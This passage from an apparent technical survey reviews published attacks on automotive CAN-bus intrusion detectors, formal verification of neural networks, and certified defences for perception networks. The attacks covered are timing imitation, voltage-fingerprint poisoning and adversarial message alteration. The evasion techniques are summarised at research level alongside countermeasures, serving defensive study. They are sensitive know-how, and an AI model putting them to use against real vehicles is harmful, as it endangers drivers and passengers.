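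Ying, Sagong and colleagues (2018), in *Shape of the Cloak*, tested this imitation on a prototype and a real car. They also built a second detector, which calculates skew using the rules for synchronising computer clocks over the internet and caught ordinary masquerades better than the original. Imitation got past both detectors in every hardware trial. Ying and colleagues derived formulas for the attack's chance of success, which depends on how closely the attacker matches the target's skew. The predictions differed from the measured curves by at most 3.0% on average for the first detector and 5.7% for the second, so a developer can calculate how closely an attacker would have to match the skew.

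### Electrical fingerprints

Voltage looked harder to imitate. A unit sends a 0 by creating a difference of about 2 volts between the bus's two wires, and a 1 by leaving the difference near zero. The exact voltage varies between units because their regulators, grounding and transistors differ slightly. *Viden* (Cho and Shin, 2017) uses these variations to identify which unit sent a forged message after another detector has raised the alarm. It discards voltages measured while all the other units acknowledge a message together, then builds a profile of each sender and keeps updating it, because voltages drift with temperature and battery level. On a prototype and two real vehicles, it named the wrong unit 0.2% of the time. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) reports an F1 score above 99.4% for a related method tested in a laboratory and on a moving vehicle.

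Cho and Shin assumed that an attacker could shift a unit's voltage, for instance by heating the unit or draining the battery, but could not control it precisely. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker with one unit. In 2021, Bhatia, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Evading Voltage-Based Intrusion Detection on Automotive CAN* that two hijacked units could together impersonate a third. The attack succeeded in 90% of attempts against one leading detector and in all attempts against Viden. In a real car, it made the dashboard show false engine speeds without setting off an alarm.

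The attack exploited the drift in voltages. One detector tolerated temperature changes of only 6 °C, and another did badly beyond 10 °C, so most such detectors have to relearn the fingerprints regularly, perhaps daily. The two hijacked units corrupted what the detector learned during this relearning. Bhatia and colleagues note that one existing detector would resist the attack if it could work without relearning. They also propose changing part of the message identifiers while the detector relearns, which prevented the attack in their tests. This change raised bus load by at most 13% during relearning and delayed messages by no more than 50 microseconds.

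Timing and voltage detectors both depend on hardware that a remote attacker cannot alter, but in both cases the attackers changed the measurements instead. Adding measuring equipment does not necessarily help. Ying and colleagues cite work showing that the extra wires for voltage detectors can create new ways to attack the bus.

### Message contents

The third type of detector checks whether a message's data makes sense. Manufacturers rarely publish what each bit means, so researchers infer it from how the bits behave in normal traffic. The detector usually ignores constant bits, counters and checksums, and uses the on-off flags and physical values such as speed.

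A neural network then learns normal traffic in one of two ways. A predictor reads recent messages and forecasts the next. An autoencoder compresses messages into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them, which works well only for data like its training data. If x is the actual data and x̂ the forecast or reconstruction, the anomaly score is the size of the difference between them,

a(x) = ‖x − x̂‖,

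and the detector raises an alarm when a(x) exceeds a threshold θ. Developers typically set θ from the scores of normal messages that they kept out of the training data. Suppose a network predicts a speed of 50 km/h and θ corresponds to an error of 5. A message reporting 52 passes and one reporting 90 triggers an alarm, but so might a genuine message during an emergency stop. A higher threshold avoids some of these false alarms but gives an attacker more room.

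To evade the detector, an attacker needs data that scores below θ and still has the intended effect on the car. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested how often gradient-based attacks from image research could find such data. They attacked six detectors:

- an autoencoder that checks one message at a time,
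- CANdito, a larger autoencoder that reconstructs 40 messages together,
- four predictors, a short and a long version of each of two types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, which read 39 messages and forecast the next.

The first dataset, ReCAN, contains over two hours of driving in an Alfa Romeo Giulia. The team added five kinds of artificial attack: random values, a gradual change of one signal to a random value, a gradual change of one signal to zero, recorded messages replacing genuine ones, and recorded messages inserted among genuine ones. The second dataset, Car-Hacking, contains real attacks that falsified the engine speed and gear of a moving car.

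Longari and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge has the detector itself. One with partial knowledge has the detector's training data but not its design, and one with no knowledge has only separate traffic from a similar car. In the last two cases, the attacker trains a stand-in detector, develops an attack against it, and then uses that attack on the real detector. For the similar car, the study used traffic from the same car at a different time, which probably made the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice.

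The table shows detection rates for messages with random values, using the most successful alteration for each detector and level of knowledge.

| Detector | Unaltered attack | Altered, full knowledge | Altered, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| CANdito | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Short LSTM | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Long LSTM | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
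| Short GRU | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Long GRU | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Even before any evasion, more than half of the short LSTM's alarms in this test were false. For CANdito, the figure was 22%.

The short LSTM's fall from 0.89 to 0.29 somewhat exaggerates the danger. A message with random values has no particular purpose, so an attacker can change it freely. The alterations moved the most affected signal in each message by an average of 79% of its range. In a more realistic test, the gradual change to a random value, the detection rate fell from 0.63 to 0.17, with an average change of 13%.

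On ReCAN, the largest drop in detection was 39 percentage points when the attacker had partial knowledge, for the long GRU on inserted recordings, and 43 points with no knowledge, for the single-message autoencoder on the gradual change to zero. Averaged over all tests, the strongest method reduced detection by 31 points with full knowledge and by about 10 with partial or no knowledge. Keeping the detector's design and weights secret therefore seems to matter much more than hiding its training data.

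On the Car-Hacking dataset, all six detectors caught every unaltered attack. But for attacks that sent false engine speeds, an attacker with no knowledge reduced the detection rate of five detectors to 0.15 with very small alterations. Longari and colleagues suggest that the signals in this dataset are almost constant, which makes the original attacks easy to detect. A perfect score on Car-Hacking is therefore poor evidence that a detector would withstand an attacker who adapts.

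### Is CANdito really more robust?

CANdito had the highest average detection rate at every level of knowledge, and its small loss under full knowledge looks like good evidence of robustness. But in the table above, attacks transferred from another detector did slightly more damage to CANdito than attacks made with full knowledge of it. On falsified gear data the gap was enormous. Attacks on CANdito itself had no effect, while one transferred from the single-message autoencoder cut its detection rate from 1.00 to 0.14. (The study's text says that nothing evaded CANdito on this dataset, but its table of results shows this exception.)

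As with gradient masking in image classifiers, such a result means the direct attack was weak. The attacks on CANdito barely changed the messages (by an average of 1% of a signal's range or less in the random-value test), which also suggests the search got stuck. CANdito may still be the best of the six, since it usually withstood transferred attacks too. But the fall from 0.98 to 0.89 doesn't show how it would do against a competent attack designed for it.

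### Alterations that backfire

Some altered messages were easier to detect than the originals. This makes sense for replayed recordings, which are genuine messages sent at the wrong time. The single-message autoencoder cannot detect them unaltered, but an alteration can make them unfamiliar, and its detection rate then rose from zero to as much as 7%. The larger increases, of up to 17 points on the gradual change to zero, more likely come from a mismatch between the test messages and the baseline, because they occurred even when the average alteration rounded to zero.

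Other alterations evaded the detector but made the attack harmless. When the attacker tried to move one signal gradually to a false value, the search often pushed it back to almost exactly what the genuine unit would have sent. Longari and colleagues judged this from plots of selected examples and had no vehicle on which to test the altered messages, so nobody knows what share of the evasions would have remained dangerous. The detection rates therefore overstate the threat by an unknown amount.

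### The 2026 test on the ROAD dataset

Detectors can also fail by flagging genuine messages, and an attacker might cause these false alarms deliberately so that the driver or manufacturer stops trusting the detector. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests for both false alarms and missed attacks on ROAD, a dataset of traffic recorded from a real car on a test stand. Hossain and Moriano trained five classifiers on messages labelled normal or malicious: a small neural network, a single decision tree, and three methods that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost). Each classifier judged one message at a time from its eight data bytes. The attacker could change each byte by up to 1 or 5 steps out of 255.

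False alarms were hard to induce. At most 1.8% of altered normal messages triggered one, and usually well below 1% did, although even that rate would mean frequent false alarms on a busy network. Missed attacks were easier to induce. The table shows the share of malicious messages that each classifier missed when the attack falsely reported that the reversing lights were on and the messages were altered by the strongest of three methods.

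| Classifier | Unaltered | Changes of up to 1 step | Changes of up to 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 39.3% | 92.7% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 14.6% | 50.3% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 53.5% | 93.4% |
| Neural network | 11.0% | 20.7% | 45.5% |

Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees offers the best compromise. It held up better than the other tree methods in most tests, but when the attack falsely reported the lights off, it missed 99.7% of altered messages, compared with 43% of unaltered ones. They also report that the neural network failed completely on false coolant temperatures. That test included six altered messages, and the network had already missed all 88 unaltered messages of the same type, so the result cannot show what effect the alterations had.

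The two weaker attacks had no effect on any of the tree-based classifiers in the test shown above. One of them takes repeated small steps along the gradient, as the strongest attack does, but starts from the original message instead of a randomly changed one. The random start therefore seems to have made the difference, probably because the neural network's gradients, which the team used for all the attacks, were close to zero at the original messages. If so, a better attack could cause more missed detections and perhaps more false alarms. The team does not claim that the altered messages kept their intended effect, and they may not have, since a change of one step can reverse an on-off flag.

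Adversarial training is an obvious remedy. Longari and colleagues cite earlier work on a different in-vehicle network, where attacks reduced a detector's success rate to 2% and retraining on altered messages restored it to about 98%. The restored rate would be stronger evidence if it came from a new attack aimed at the retrained detector. Longari and colleagues also warn that retraining may increase false alarms on the CAN bus.

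### Why forging messages is harder than altering images

Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker can change each of them slightly without altering what a person sees. A CAN message has at most eight bytes of data, and some of those hold constants, counters or checksums that must be correct. The attacker also has to keep the identifier and length, because other units would ignore or reject an unexpected combination. Every value must be a whole number in its permitted range. With so few values available, changing any one of them is more likely to alter the message's meaning, which helps to explain why so many messages that evaded detection no longer worked as attacks.

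Attackers also have limited time, because the attacks in Longari and colleagues' study tried up to 50 successive changes to a message, while some CAN messages are due every 10 milliseconds. The team therefore tested whether an attacker could prepare a sequence in advance and wait for suitable traffic. For two of the 12 message types, whose signals change slowly, prepared sequences evaded detection in 95% of cases when the traffic before them closely matched the original, and one sequence had nearly 1,800 possible insertion points. Suitable moments were rare for the other ten types. By contrast, the universal image changes that Deng and colleagues tested on steering networks worked on almost any frame.

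These limits do not protect against an attacker who replays genuine messages, because their contents are valid. When recordings replaced genuine messages at the normal rate, CANdito caught 36% of the replayed messages and the other detectors caught 27% or less, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade them. A detector that combined contents with timing and voltage would be harder to evade, since the attacker would have to imitate all three at once, but none of these studies tested such a combination against an attacker who knew about it.

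### Attacks that leave no trace on the bus

All of these detectors are designed to detect an attacker who is already on the network, so they would miss an attack that only changes what the perception system detects. If a printed pattern makes that system report a stop sign that does not exist, the planner outputs a stop. The correct control unit then sends a genuine braking command at the usual time, with its usual voltage and with contents that match a normal stop. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the same messages would appear on the bus if the sign were real.

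A CAN detector would also miss most tampering with camera images inside the car. One uncompressed greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels would fill 38,400 eight-byte messages. A bus running at the common speed of 500 kilobits a second would take more than eight seconds to carry them, so live video has to use a faster connection. If an attacker alters the images there, the steering commands that follow on the CAN bus are again genuine. An intrusion detection system on the CAN bus may help a manufacturer comply with regulations that require cyberattack detection, but attacks on perception need a separate defence.

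## How a neural network is formally verified

Formal verification can rule out all successful attacks within a defined set of inputs if its computation succeeds, whereas testing a defence with attacks leaves open the possibility of a better attack. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and networks that are easy to verify are usually less accurate.

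### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to show that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives the standard version for a classifier. X contains every image within a distance ε of some image x₀, and Y contains every output in which the correct class scores higher than all the others. For a steering network, Y could contain all angles within a tolerance τ of the angle for the unaltered frame. In both cases X is the disturbance set, and a successful proof is a certificate only for that property on that set.

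An attack can disprove a property by finding one input that violates it, called a counterexample. Testing cannot prove that a property holds, because the proof must cover infinitely many inputs. A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true one.

Most fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some it cannot. If the whole set lies within Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the network may never produce those outputs, so the verdict is "unknown". This means only that the method found neither a proof nor a counterexample. A complete method can also end without an answer if it runs out of time.

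A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the main methods work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x, for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Here the two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x, so y falls from 1.5 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0, then rises to 0.5 at x = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1.5]. Suppose that y is safe between −0.1 and 2. A graph is enough to show that this network is safe, but a network with thousands of inputs cannot be graphed.

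### Interval bounds

Bound propagation passes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. In its simplest form, it computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie within r of a centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying ReLU to both ends of each output range gives the input ranges for the next layer.

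In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], and −0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the ranges gives [−0.5, 2.5], which crosses both safety limits, so the verdict is "unknown". The value 2.5 would require x to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the other two. Interval arithmetic includes this value because it treats the three terms as independent. In a deep network, this overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer. However, the method takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

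### Linear bounds and CROWN

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the lower slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A neuron whose input range does not cross zero is stable, meaning that it is always active or always inactive, and it needs no approximation.

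The upper lines in the example are 0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(x) and −0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(−x). Adding them to −0.5x gives y ≤ 1 − 0.5x, which is at most 1.5. With both lower slopes set to 0, y ≥ −0.5x, which is at least −0.5. The range is now [−0.5, 1.5], which proves that y stays below 2 but doesn't settle whether it stays above −0.1.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) extended the idea to whole networks with many types of neuron, in a method called CROWN. To find a lower bound, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. It ends with a linear function of the input,

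f(x) ≥ a·x + b.

If each input value can move by at most ε from x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ + b − ε Σ|a_i|. The lines depend on l and u for every neuron, so CROWN first finds these values by making the same calculation for the earlier layers.

The choice of lower slopes matters a good deal. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that no slope between 0 and 1 is tightest everywhere, and that tighter lines around individual neurons can even loosen the bound on the output. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons in the example,

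y ≥ (α₁ − α₂ − 0.5)x.

Setting α₁ to 0.5 and α₂ to 0 cancels x and gives the exact lower bound y ≥ 0. The range becomes [0, 1.5], which proves the network safe. Setting both slopes to 1 would have left the lower bound at −0.5.

A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to search for good slopes, much as an attack uses them to search for a harmful image. If the search finds poor slopes, the bound is still valid but looser, which makes the network look less safe than it is. A poor attack instead makes the network look safer than it is, which is how defensive distillation came to look so strong.

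### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes usually leave a gap in a larger network. Branch and bound closes it by dividing the problem into parts. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two simple cases. For x from 0 to 1, only the first neuron is active, so y = 0.5x, which lies in [0, 0.5]. For x from −1 to 0, only the second is active, so y = −1.5x, which lies in [0, 1.5]. Together they give the exact range, [0, 1.5]. (Interval arithmetic would still give [−0.5, 1.5] after this split, because it continues to treat x and −0.5x as independent.)

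The general procedure is as follows:

1. Compute bounds for the whole input set, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
3. Split the problem into parts and compute bounds for each part.
4. Discard the parts that satisfy the property, and keep splitting the others until none remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

A verifier can split the inputs or the neurons. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 parts, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons, creating one branch where a neuron is active and another where it is inactive. Once a branch fixes the state of every neuron, the network is linear there and an exact answer is possible, so the method is complete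 given enough time.

Splitting a neuron adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, that a simple range of inputs cannot express. Older tools passed the condition to a linear programming solver, which is slow. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include it in bound propagation. Whenever z(x) ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0,

f(x) ≥ f(x) − βz(x),

so a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on f. Take the branch of the example where x ≥ 0 and y = 0.5x. A method that still let x range from −1 to 1 would get a lower bound of −0.5. Subtracting βx with β = 0.5 leaves exactly 0. The method searches for good values of β in the same way as for good slopes, and it runs efficiently on graphics processors. Wang and Zhang's team measured speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programming. The verifier that combines the two searches is called α,β-CROWN.

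### Reluplex and exact solving

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier complete method that works directly with the two states of each ReLU. If every neuron's state is known, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input violates the property. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of states, which for 300 neurons is about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check.

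Reluplex avoids most of these cases by delaying the choice between a neuron's active and inactive states. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and uses an extended form of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It initially lets a neuron's output differ from the ReLU of its input, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that neuron five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, which often determines whether they are active or inactive too. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

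If Reluplex finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample to the property. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds. Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete, although their software used rounded arithmetic, which weakens the guarantee in practice.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Problems in this class have solutions that are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The argument starts from 3-SAT, a problem known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses of three terms, where each term is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes at least one term true in every clause.

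Any such formula can become a network. The inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU ensures that a clause with several true terms counts once. The last layer adds the results for the n clauses, and its output can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

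The published proof of NP-hardness had a gap. A network's inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But x = 0.5 also meets this requirement, because the sum there is 0. A variable can then be half true, and a formula that contradicts itself can pass. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this flaw and another, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

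NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

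### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had considered replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both.

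The table shows some of the properties and the total time Reluplex took for the networks it solved.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 | both hold for all | 11 hours |
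| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a mismatch between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team expected retraining to fix it. 35 of the 36 networks violated another property, that "clear" is never the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the team later judged this behaviour acceptable. A counterexample therefore shows that a network violates a written property, but people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

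The cases Reluplex solved across all ten properties took about ten days of computing. Modern tools are far faster. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, drawn from the same ten properties, within the limit of 116 seconds each. On the distant-aircraft property, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network it solved. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 results in the published list, which appear to be for that property. Part of the improvement comes from better hardware. These proofs cover only the advice the networks give, and showing that aircraft following it stay apart also requires a model of how they move.

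### What verification tools can do now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance combines a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

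The 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a driving network. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN solved every instance. It solved 91% of the instances in the remaining benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks deliberately leave out easy instances, while others use networks much smaller than those in a car.

The competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN found, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Standard attacks therefore find most of the known counterexamples, and most of the progress since CROWN has been in proving properties.

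The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on benchmarks related to driving or vision. The cruise-control benchmark belongs to a separate, extended track.

| Benchmark | Network size | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detector (YOLO) | reduced version for 52 × 52 images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
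| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5–68 million parameters | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not listed | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The weights in these networks are limited to +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the best network classifies 96% of unaltered German signs correctly. The benchmark has 45 instances, which combine nine images with five sizes of pixel change, from 1 to 15. The tools found counterexamples for 36 instances, so high accuracy on normal signs did not make the networks robust. Nobody knows whether the other nine have counterexamples. The networks' step-shaped activation functions probably make proofs harder, since two straight lines fit a step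 poorly.

The object detector did much better, but its designers had prepared it for verification by replacing most of the network with a much smaller one and using adversarial training. The property also requires only that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. The images have 2,704 pixels, compared with 307,200 in a 640 × 480 camera frame.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16, the largest network in the table, but some of those properties let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 instances remained unsolved even though each pixel could change by only one brightness step out of 255. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. (A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances,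 but the benchmark excludes nearly all properties with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof.)

### Making a network easier to verify

One approach is to use a smaller network. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used distillation to train steering networks for a simulator, aiming to make the students small enough to verify. Their four students had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, compared with about 107,000 for the type of network they used as a teacher. The largest student, which was only slightly smaller than that, had to steer in four kinds of visibility on a road that needed more detailed images. For the same number of neurons, a deeper network had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so when a student needed more capacity, the team made its layers wider rather than adding more.

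Networks that compute the same function in different ways can have different bounds. The two-neuron example equals 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5x, which needs only one neuron, but interval arithmetic gives this form looser bounds of [−1.5, 3.5], compared with the earlier [−0.5, 2.5]. A training method can therefore favour weights that give tight bounds.

Interval bounds are cheap enough to compute at every training step. Let δ be a harmful change that an attack has found for image x with correct class y. Let f_worst be a set of logits that combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. A method called MTL-IBP minimises

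(1 − w) · L(f(x + δ), y) + w · L(f_worst, y),

where L is the usual classification loss and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The attack may miss the most harmful change, so the first loss can be too low. The interval bounds include impossible outputs, so the second can be too high. The true worst loss lies between them. With w = 0 the method is ordinary adversarial training, and a larger w puts more emphasis on tight bounds.

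Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change to the image alters the network's correct answer. The last column shows the share for which α,β-CROWN reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | No answer |
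|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a network for verification greatly reduces its accuracy on clean images. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests of distillation, ordinary small networks classified over 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With training for changes of 2 steps, clean accuracy falls to about 84%, and with training for 8 steps it falls to 57%. Tight bounds require the output to change little when pixels change, which probably forces the network to ignore faint details that help it tell objects apart.

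Certified accuracy can also underestimate a network's robustness, because it counts every "unknown" as a failure. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2 steps, the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on how many of the unknown cases are safe. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN used about 35 days of computing time on the 2,994 images for which it found no answer.

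## Certificates for perception networks

Bound propagation can prove that no small, independent change to the pixels alters a network's answer, but mostly for networks that are small or have lost much of their accuracy. Research on training networks for such proofs still uses small images. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests its method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Other methods can certify larger networks, or cover disturbances that matter more on a road, such as stickers and changes in lighting.

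### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it never examines the network's inner workings. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every colour value. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that, if p is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every image within a straight-line distance

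R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The proof considers the worst network consistent with p, the one whose winning class loses probability fastest as the image moves. That network gives the winning class on one side of a flat boundary and a different class on the other, with the boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. If an attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards the boundary, the winning class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = R.

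With σ = 0.25, colour values running from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing them all by the same amount gives a total distance of √3072, or about 55, times that amount. The certificate therefore allows a change of about 0.0105 per value, or 2.7 brightness steps out of 255. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 steps, so the network must recognise signs through heavy noise, which usually requires training on noisy images. That requirement may partly explain why smoothing did so badly on one network in the tests of LAMDA, which allowed training on clean images only.

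Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer counts votes and calculates a lower bound on p at a chosen confidence level. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies, even if the network gives the same answer on all of them. At 30 camera frames a second, the network would have to run more than 20,000 times a second. The certificate also applies only to the voting procedure, so a car that ran the network once per image to save time would lose the guarantee.

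A radius of 0.58 gives almost no guarantee against a sticker. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3 or 1.73, three times the radius. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels that shifts each of its 75 values by half the brightness range changes the image by a distance of 4.3. Covering that distance at p = 0.99 would take noise with a standard deviation nearly twice the full brightness range, which would obscure the sign.

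### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate uses a different disturbance set. The attacker may put anything inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image, but cannot change anything outside it.

One approach classifies parts of the image separately and takes a vote, so that a patch can change only some of the votes. Suppose a network classifies a 32-pixel-wide image 32 times, each time from a strip four columns wide. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. It can take eight votes from the right class and give them to another, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. But a narrow strip shows little of an object, which can lower accuracy. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three defences that vote on parts of an image, with clean accuracy of 69% to 71% on ImageNet, compared with about 81% for defences that use masks.

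PatchCleanser, a masking defence from 2022, works as follows:

1. Cover the image with each of 36 overlapping masks in turn and classify every masked copy. The masks overlap enough for any allowed patch to fit completely under at least one.
2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
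4. If no answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

PatchCleanser certifies a clean image if the network classifies it correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask covers it completely, so the answer under that mask is right and stays right whichever second mask the defence adds. If the answer under any other mask is wrong, it changes when a second mask covers the patch and restores the right answer, so the defence rejects it.

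Road signs are hard to certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. An ordinary small network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the border, but 50–59% with each of the four central masks. With the digits hidden, a 30 limit looks the same as an 80 limit, and none of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified. The team therefore trained networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often.

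| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under tested patches |
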